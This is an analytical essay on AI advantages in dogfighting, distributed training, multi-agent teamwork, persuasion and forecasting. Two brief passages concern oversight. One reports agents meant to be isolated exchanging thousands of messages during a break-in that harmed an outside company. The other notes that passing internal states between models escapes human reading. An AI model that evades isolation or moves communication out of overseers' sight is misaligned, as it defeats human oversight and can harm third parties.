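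In a normal gun fight each pilot tries to get behind the other, where he can shoot without being shot at. Heron's program often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft rushed towards each other. Adrian Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, describe the simulated gun as a cone that reached one degree to each side of the aircraft's nose and did damage between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Suppose the two aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. The time available for shooting is:

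(3,000 − 500) / 1,760 ≈ 1.4 seconds

A pilot who needs a quarter of a second to respond to what he sees can correct his aim five times before the aircraft pass each other. A program that adjusts its controls ten times a second can make 14 corrections, without hand tremor. AlphaStar's bursts in combat are very similar, because they are also short periods in which a great deal depends on control that people can't match.

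The simulation made this easier than it would be in the air. The program received the exact position, speed and direction of both aircraft at every moment, while Banger had to keep his opponent in sight. With the cone, the program only had to point at the target's current position, whereas a pilot firing real shells has to aim ahead of the target because a shell takes most of a second to travel 3,000 feet.

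It also ignored the rules that American pilots train under, which forbid them to come within 500 feet of each other or make head-on gun attacks, because a small mistake could cause a collision. The program risked only a simulated aircraft. Banger had avoided such attacks throughout his career, so he had not practised making or escaping them. By the fifth fight he had changed his tactics, and he lasted longer before losing. With a few weeks' practice he might have done considerably better.

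DARPA did not run any rounds with noisy sensors or with head-on shots banned. The trials therefore show that a program could win with all its advantages combined, but not how much each one contributed, because measuring that required flying real aircraft.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

The US Air Force's X-62A is an F-16 rebuilt so that a computer can fly it while pilots on board stand ready to take over. Programs trained in simulation first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents. One of the companies involved was Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Engineers repeatedly changed the software between flights, altering more than 100,000 lines over 21 flights.

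In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft started in defensive and offensive positions and later flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. This time the program had to obey the training rules, and the pilots on board never had to take over during a fight.

The Air Force did not say who won. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores. A program can therefore fly a real fighter safely at close quarters while following human rules, and apparently well enough to win sometimes. There is no public evidence that a program has come close to repeating the simulated 5–0 result in real aircraft. The rules also excluded the head-on gun attacks that had made Heron's program so successful.

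The flights were a weaker test of the other simulated advantage, perfect information. The X-62A had no radar at the time, so its computer presumably received the other aircraft's position over a data link, which an enemy would not provide.

Drone racing gives better evidence about imperfect sensors. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced a small drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift worked out its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and it won 15 of 25 races. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the human pilots, although the pilots' video had four times the frame rate of Swift's camera. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single camera, beat three former champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. A machine can therefore keep an advantage in control when it relies on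 real sensors in physical flight. However, drone racing doesn't involve opponents who shoot or hide, and Swift's lead was much smaller than five to nil.

Military tests have since moved to fights at longer range. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, a program by the German company Helsing, on three flights of a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for attacks with long-range missiles and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen. In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a missile over Australia, with crews in other aircraft taking part in the attack. In February 2026 General Atomics flew its uncrewed YFQ-42A with software that carried out orders from an operator on the ground.

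These flights are better evidence of how well the software works with aircraft, missiles and crews than of whether it can outfly people. A target drone doesn't fight like a trained pilot, and Saab didn't present its flights as a contest.

### Fair play in games and in war

Critics of AlphaStar objected that it had won by clicking better than a person can. This was a reasonable objection to claims about its strategy, but it would not matter to an air force. A program that can hold its aim for 1.4 seconds in a head-on pass can destroy an enemy aircraft as effectively as one that thinks of a brilliant manoeuvre. Navies accepted this long ago. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, follow and shoot at an incoming missile on its own, because a person would usually be too slow.

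The training rules that Heron's program broke also exist to protect pilots and aircraft in peacetime. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to lose, so its owner might accept a much higher risk of collision, especially if the aircraft costs far less than the fighter it is attacking. Tactics that looked like cheating in the simulator could then be sound, and the other side would have to prepare for them.

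Dogfights are rare, though. In a 2015 study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, John Stillion found that guns had almost disappeared from air combat since the Vietnam War and that long-range missiles mattered much more. Pilots increasingly win by detecting the enemy first and firing from a good position. Precise control still helps them get into position, as in Saab's tests, but radar, missiles and information from other aircraft probably matter more than a steady aim.

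Fast and exact control is also dangerous when the machine misidentifies its target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had very little time to decide whether to fire, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. A slower weapon would have left more time to notice the mistake.

It is uncertain how long such an advantage would last. A rival can build similar software, or could capture a copy and practise against it as often as Sandholm recommended for AlphaStar. Good control in a fight also does not help with deciding which fights to have. Much of the work in a war consists of tasks such as choosing targets, which staffs do over minutes or hours, so responding a fifth of a second sooner gains nothing there.

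## Copies that share what they learn

An air force could put one trained program in any number of aircraft. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, stresses that such copies can also study different things at the same time and then combine what they have learned, whereas people can share what they learn only slowly, by talking and writing.

### Hinton's argument

In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton imagines thousands of identical programs studying thousands of different datasets. They share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, so each benefits from all the data. Stellar Moments, a website that summarises one of his lectures, includes his comparison with a thousand friends at a university that offers a thousand courses, each taking a different one. If the friends could keep sharing weights as they studied,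 after a few years they would all know the content of every course.

People have to share what they learn in sentences, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, which by Shannon's estimate is about 20 words. Hinton's figure for machines changes from talk to talk. Another summary on Stellar Moments describes two programs sharing a billion bits, ten million times as much as a sentence. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits, ten billion times as much as a sentence. The abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes the sharing only as "millions of times more efficient". These ratios should not be treated as measurements, because he seems to be illustrating a scale.

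Hinton also uses the argument to explain why chatbots know so much. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he says that a person's brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the person lives for only two or three billion seconds. He says a large language model has only about a trillion connections but thousands of times more experience. The claim about experience is roughly right for text, since the 10 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's four-bit experiment would take more than a thousand lifetimes to read aloud. Most human experience isn't text, though, so the comparison is of little use for skills such as walking or judging a face.

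Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event* (Sorensen, 2023) reports that two of his reasons for warning about AI that year were the ability of digital copies to share what they learn and the rapid progress of language models.

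### Why brains cannot share in this way

Making the parts of a digital computer behave exactly as designed takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets the same weights work on any suitable machine. Hinton calls such a program immortal because, if a fire destroyed the computers, the owner could load a saved file onto new ones.

He contrasts this with very low-power analogue computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Their parts needn't match, because each machine learns settings that suit its own parts. Suppose a task requires a signal to pass through unchanged, and one component delivers 10 per cent too much. Training would arrive at a setting of about 0.91, since 1.1 × 0.91 is about 1. If the same component on a second machine delivers 10 per cent too little, copying the setting gives 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. With billions of components,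 each wrong by a different amount, the copied settings would be useless.

When such a machine breaks, what it learned is lost, so Hinton calls this "mortal computation". He thinks human knowledge is mortal too, because it lies in the connections of one particular brain. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a learning method for such hardware, describes a trade-off in which designers would lose the ability to copy a program to millions of machines but might save a great deal of energy.

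Averaging is even more demanding than copying, because each weight has to do the same job in every copy. We have no reason to expect a connection in one person's brain to have an exact counterpart in anyone else's. Digital networks that start training from different random weights usually have the same problem. One network may use its first unit to detect vertical edges and its second to detect horizontal ones, while another does the reverse. Averaging the two networks would produce two units that detect neither properly. Researchers can sometimes rearrange the units to match before averaging, but they can't simply do so for networks with different designs.

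Models can share what they learn by averaging their weights only if they are close variants of the same model, so this advantage belongs to whoever holds that model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could not average their models' weights even if they wanted to cooperate.

Minds that aren't identical can still teach each other by example. Hinton suggests that a young analogue computer could learn to imitate an old one's outputs, but he calls education "a slow and painful process". Developers do something similar when they train a small digital model to imitate a large one. The large model can provide a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than a single token, but the small model still needs many examples.

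### How copies average what they learn

Data-parallel training is a standard way to train a network on many processors. All copies of the network start with the same weights, and each receives different examples. Each copy then computes a gradient, a list showing how quickly its error would rise if each weight increased. It does this with backpropagation, a method Hinton helped introduce, which works backwards from the error and calculates the effects of all the weights together. Changing the weights one at a time to measure their effects would take far too long.

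The copies average their gradients, g₁ to gₙ, and all make the same change:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the change.

A model with one weight is enough to show this. Suppose it predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres, x, by a price per kilometre, w. Copy A sees a trip of 1 kilometre that cost £3, and copy B a trip of 2 kilometres that cost £4. If the error is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual fare, y, the gradient is 2x(wx − y). With w starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1:

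| Step | w before | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Average | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −4.0 | −8.0 | −6.0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −3.0 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.90 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 | 2.05 |

Both copies end up at 2.20. A's trip alone would have given £3 per kilometre and B's £2, so each copy has learned something from an example it never saw, but the result fits neither trip exactly. A large network can fit more examples at once because different facts can depend on different combinations of weights, though they still interfere with one another somewhat.

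One processor that handled both trips itself and averaged the gradients would have arrived at exactly the same weights. The copies are identical before each step and identical again after it, so Hinton's thousand students are closer to one student with a thousand pairs of eyes. What the extra copies save is time, and they save a great deal of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens:

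6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A single Rubin processor running at its top four-bit speed would need about 54 years, and a thousand of them would need about 20 days if exchanging gradients took no time.

### Thirteen thousand years of speech

The gradient of a trillion-weight model is as long as the list of weights. At 16 bits per number, it comes to 16 trillion bits. For a person talking at 39 bits per second, the rate that Coupé and colleagues measured, sending it would take:

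16 × 10¹² / 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

The link between two Rubin processors can carry the same number of bits in under a second.

This is correct as a statement about bits, but it greatly exaggerates how much the copies teach each other. They all already have the old weights, so the gradient can't contain more information than the new examples. Suppose the copies read 10 million tokens between them in one step. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that is at most 40 million bits. A person could speak that much in about 12 days.

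If the step takes the machines ten seconds, they are still about 100,000 times faster than the speaker, and a human listener would forget most of what she heard. That advantage is very large, but much smaller than the ratio of 13,000 years to one second.

The copies could instead send each other the text. Ten million tokens, at about 17 bits each to pick from a vocabulary of 100,000, take 170 million bits, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of the gradient. They exchange gradients anyway, using more bandwidth to save computation, because otherwise every copy would have to process all the text itself. People can easily send each other books, but they can't transfer the effect of having read them.

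### Training with less communication

If most of the exchanged bits are redundant, copies should be able to learn almost as well while sending far fewer. DiLoCo, a method introduced by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, tests this. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains that each copy trains separately for a fixed number of steps before the copies synchronise. Each copy then sends the change in its weights, and the average change determines the new weights from which they all resume training. The copies become different during the separate steps, unlike in ordinary data-parallel training.

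*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) summarises the earlier results. With up to eight copies, DiLoCo predicted text as well as ordinary data-parallel training, and it could tolerate delays of several seconds at each synchronisation. Work on models with up to 10 billion weights reduced communication by a factor of up to 500. In the example above, a 500-fold reduction would cut the average exchange per step from 13,000 years of speech to about 26 years.

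Later methods remove other obstacles:

- DiLoCo still sends all the weights in one burst, so the connection needs to be fast for a short time. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the copies send one part after another, use fewer bits per number and continue training during the exchange.
- A failed synchronisation can make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets copies mix their weights approximately, without forcing all of them into exact agreement each time.
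- Each machine normally needs enough memory to update the entire model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) avoids this for models built from "experts". It trained one with 2 billion weights on 16 separate graphics processors connected over the internet, and the model performed about as well as centrally trained ones.
- *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives further training to existing models whose layers are spread over several machines. Compressing the signals between layers made training up to nine times faster on slow connections, and also compressing the exchange between copies made it more than 40 times faster. The results were as good as without compression, or better.

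These methods weaken the idea that the copies succeed because they exchange trillions of bits at a time. They also make it easier to benefit from shared learning, because people could train a model together without putting all their processors in one building. But the published results so far are for models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a loss of quality too small to notice at 2 billion weights might be noticeable at a trillion.

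### What copies share after training

Hinton's argument concerns training. Companies normally freeze a model's weights before release, and all the copies that answer customers use the same frozen weights. If an accountant explains her filing system to a chatbot, the explanation goes into that conversation's context window, and the copy talking to her colleague learns nothing from it. Many products can save notes for later conversations, but the model has to read them again as text.

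Companies have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. They test a model before release, and the results are a less reliable guide to its behavior if it changes afterward. New training can damage old skills. Users may also teach a model the wrong things, as Microsoft found in 2016, when people on Twitter got its chatbot Tay to post racist abuse within a day.

Developers can still use conversations to train a later version, so experience from many copies may reach all of them after some months. The delay can be much shorter for a narrow product. In September 2025 the company Cursor said it updated its code suggestion model several times a day, using people's reactions to the suggestions.

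Between updates, copies mostly communicate by writing. A model that produces 100 tokens per second writes roughly 400 bits per second by Shannon's estimate, about ten times the rate of speech. Because the copies are then using the same channel as people, their lead in communication falls from Hinton's factor of millions or billions to a factor of about ten. However, they also read much faster than people, and any number of them can read the same message at once.

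### Passing internal states between models

Researchers have tried to let deployed models send each other more information than text can carry. A model discards most of the information in its internal lists of numbers when it writes a token. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds about 65,000 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. One model could instead pass such lists directly to another.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its layers, combined its internal activity with that of another model, and let the computation continue. On some tasks, this method performed up to 27 per cent better than exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computing.

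In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues had one model pass another the numbers it had stored about text it had read. Different models store these numbers differently, so the researchers trained a small network to translate them. Average accuracy was about 3 to 5 per cent higher than when the models communicated in text, and answers came about twice as fast.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiaru Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents reason in internal states and pass those states on, without extra training. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6 per cent, and the system generated 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast.

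The time savings are more impressive than the accuracy gains. In the second study, a channel thousands of times wider improved answers by only a few per cent, which is further evidence that raw bits are a poor measure of shared knowledge. The "up to" figures in the other two studies are best cases. All three studies used fairly small open models, and larger ones might gain more or less. This kind of sharing is also harder to supervise, because a supervisor can read messages in English but not a list of 4,096 numbers.

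### When several agents do better than one

Even perfect communication between copies would help only if the task benefits from several workers. Yubin Kim and colleagues examined this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and comparable token budgets, so a team couldn't outperform a single agent just by doing more work.

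The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different figures separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On web research, a team whose members communicated directly did 9 per cent better. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. This is what one would expect from Amdahl's law, and the agents also had to use part of their budget to communicate with each other.

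Adding agents also tended to bring little benefit, or to do harm, once a single agent succeeded on roughly 45 per cent of a task. Errors spread most when agents worked separately without anything checking their results. In teams with a coordinator, the coordinator caught many of the errors.

It is easy to overestimate the benefit of teamwork when the token budget isn't fixed. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on its own test of research questions. But it also reported that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that on a related test the number of tokens used explained most of the differences in performance. A team may still be worthwhile for a customer, because a single agent can't easily make good use of so many tokens in one context window.

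Much of the apparent benefit of discussion may come from voting. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The group reaches 78 per cent without any communication between its members. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li compared debating agents with a simple vote on seven sets of language tasks, and found that the vote accounted for most of the improvement. They also proved that, under their assumptions, debate alone does not change an agent's expected chance of being right. The other agents may talk an agent out of a right answer as well as a wrong one.

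Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that, on one set of questions, when two different models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies with identical weights probably agree in their mistakes even more often. A thousand copies can therefore give the same wrong answer, and anyone counting votes would see overwhelming support for it.

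### Repeated attempts

Copies need no communication at all if a single success is enough. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | Each succeeds 30% of the time | Each succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
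| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that fits the middle column. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. At a 30 per cent success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

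The 97 per cent figure depends on several assumptions, the first being that the true success rate is 30 per cent. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. At 7 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about half.

The rate must also apply to the target in question. Suppose 30 per cent of networks have a weakness that the model always finds, and the rest have none that it can find. Its average success rate is 30 per cent, but ten attempts on the same network are no better than one. Bradley Brown and colleagues saw something like this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), where a model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of software faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. If every fault had been equally difficult, the formula would have predicted practically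 all of them. Repetition achieves little when p is close to zero, as GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts at the remaining Erdős conjectures also illustrate.

Someone also has to recognise the success. It is usually easy to detect a failing program with a test or an incomplete proof with Lean, but a bad business plan among a hundred may be harder to detect.

The formula also leaves out the consequences of failed attempts, which in a real attack can alert defenders. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of alerting a defender, ten attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once, perhaps before any had succeeded. Defenders can also use copies to search their own systems for weaknesses, and can repair what they find.

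Ten human experts could also make ten attempts, but that would take about 200 hours of scarce, expensive work. The machine's advantage here is that copying it costs little, and it would have that advantage even if the copies could not exchange any information.

Copies that do communicate are no longer independent. They can avoid repeating each other's failures, but a false conclusion reached by one can mislead them all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used ordinary messages and files, only about 60 per agent, and the incident harmed a company outside the test.

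## Persuasion and forecasting: tests outside games and calculation

A program can beat people only at tasks where people fall short of what is possible, however fast or well read it is and however many copies of it run. Machines far surpass people at chess because nobody can calculate enough moves ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of people with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought trained people were already close to the limit at both tasks.

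### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance and that no amount of skill can remove. Suppose the available news gives a government a 70 per cent chance of surviving a confidence vote. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the government survives and 0 if it falls, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average score is:

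p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, and the second is error that no forecaster can remove. On average, a perfect forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. This difference is so small compared with the luck in each outcome that it would take more than 300 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

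However, the limit depends on what the forecaster has read. Suppose there are many such votes, and local newsletters that nobody has time to read would show that half of these governments have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent. Without the newsletters, the best forecast is still 70 per cent for all of them. A program that reads the newsletters scores about 0.15 on average, so some of the error that looked irreducible came from not reading the newsletters.

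Ordinary forecasters were certainly not at the limit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It remains an open question how much more accurate than superforecasters it is possible to be.

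### Facts per conversation

Researchers can measure persuasion by how far a conversation changes someone's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

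The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some methods developed for human campaigners did worse than the instruction to be persuasive alone, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point.

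The researchers also counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models given their final training by commercial developers. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect.

This points to memory and output speed. Someone who wants to make 25 relevant claims about rail ownership has to know them and then type them while the other person waits. A model has a vast, though unreliable, store of facts in its weights and can write them out almost at once on any of the 707 issues.

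Claims became less accurate as their number grew. When one version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A model probably runs short of facts it can recall correctly when it has to produce so many. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuade people, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

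Small models can be persuasive. In one study, researchers trained another model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts of each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

### Debate champions and canvassers

These experiments had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint that they later extended. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

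| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues announced a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
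| 43 of the same debaters | Another 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues they expected to argue best, and the top performers won up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, they made 54 per cent more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. The last row of the table uses only the AI's results from the coaching experiment. Measured in the same way, the debaters had been 6.0 points behind before coaching.

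In the same experiment, debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then held some of the AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

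So the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders came from how much it could say in the time available. Participants' ratings support this. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The limited AI's conversations also averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with the debaters' 4.7, so it still wrote somewhat more in total.

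Even at human speed and without preparation, the AI matched experts who had spent about 16 hours preparing for ten issues. This advantage comes from its large memory, and it matters more for arguing about hundreds of subjects than for a single debate.

Writing even faster would probably gain the AI little. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words a reply, or about 1,900 words a conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 caused the 4.2-point drop, as the experiment suggests, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points, but another doubling would leave the participant doing little except reading.

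The researchers did not test people who had AI help during the conversation. They disabled copying and pasting to keep human debaters from using AI text, and debaters could not start typing until the other person had replied. A debater who could paste in the AI's facts might have matched the AI, but it would then be hard to tell what the debater contributed.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. Canvassers usually meet people in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

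### From experiments to political influence

Changing an opinion in an experiment is much easier than changing an election, because the researchers paid participants for their attention. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 voters and 2 per cent of them have a full conversation with its AI. If the AI moves each of these 2,000 people by 13 points, average opinion among the 100,000 moves by 0.26 points. Human persuaders who moved each person by 7 points would shift the average by 0.14 points at the same response rate, but by 0.42 points, more than the AI, if three times as many voters were willing to talk to them.

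The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI still led by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep persuading them to return for more conversations.

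Trust is another obstacle. All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or their own doctor. The researchers cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, so knowing the persuader is a machine may not protect people much.

AI changes the cost of political persuasion more than how persuasive each conversation is. The 2,000 conversations in the example would take human persuaders about 470 hours, or £65,000 at the £140 an hour the researchers paid canvassers. Copies of a model could hold them all in one evening. A campaign has a real advantage if only it has such a system. Hackenburg and colleagues report that political campaigns already use AI to text with voters. If both sides have such a system, much of the advantage may cancel out. Influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models,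 because they decide which positions the models will argue for.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting gives a cleaner test, because events eventually show who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is:

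100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores below. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each score into the probability the other team would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 70 per cent.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
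|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The Pros were clearly ahead in mid-2025, but neither of their leads in 2026 is statistically significant. In the spring, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.9 points in the Pros' favour to 2.4 in the bots'. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

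An AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, in September 2026. Bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports these places but not the points, so the winning margin is unclear. While the contest was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). One season is weak evidence, because luck affects who comes first and the best human forecasters don't all enter. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

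A third comparison also suggests parity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

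### Reading, repetition or judgement

The bots read more than people can. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes trying a system made by FutureSearch, which started three helper programs and read 16 websites within two minutes. Telling the Future describes a bot by another company, Preseen, that interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Its author, who works with Preseen, thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. But in his view, people often rely on judgement because they have no time for analysis, and a bot can simply do the analysis.

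The order in which AI caught up fits this explanation. On ForecastBench, AI first matched superforecasters on questions about data series such as share prices, where it helps to look up many past figures. About two months later, it matched them on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

Combining forecasts also helps, but only up to a point. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, combines the results of several runs. According to Metaculus, the best single bot in the spring scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as they took in weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Developers can also refine a bot on past events by giving it only the news from before an event, letting it make a forecast, changing its instructions and trying again. A person who already knows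 how the event turned out can't practise this way.

Some of the improvement must also come from better reasoning by the underlying models. Metaculus ran 65 simple bots with the same prompt but different models, and the best, which used GPT-5.1, did clearly better than the group's average. None of these bots reached the top ten in the spring tournament, though, so the leading developers' additions probably also helped. Access to news is probably not the whole explanation, because the twelve best simple bots all used the same news service and their average scores still ranged from 5.9 to 11.3, although the margins of error overlap.

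Nobody has yet compared Pros and bots on equal terms in a way that would separate these causes. Researchers could give both the same short set of documents for each question and allow each a single forecast. If the bots fell well behind, their present standing would depend mainly on how much they read and how many forecasts they make per question. The comparison would also have to control which tools the Pros use, since many human forecasters already use AI for research.

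### How much of the prediction survives

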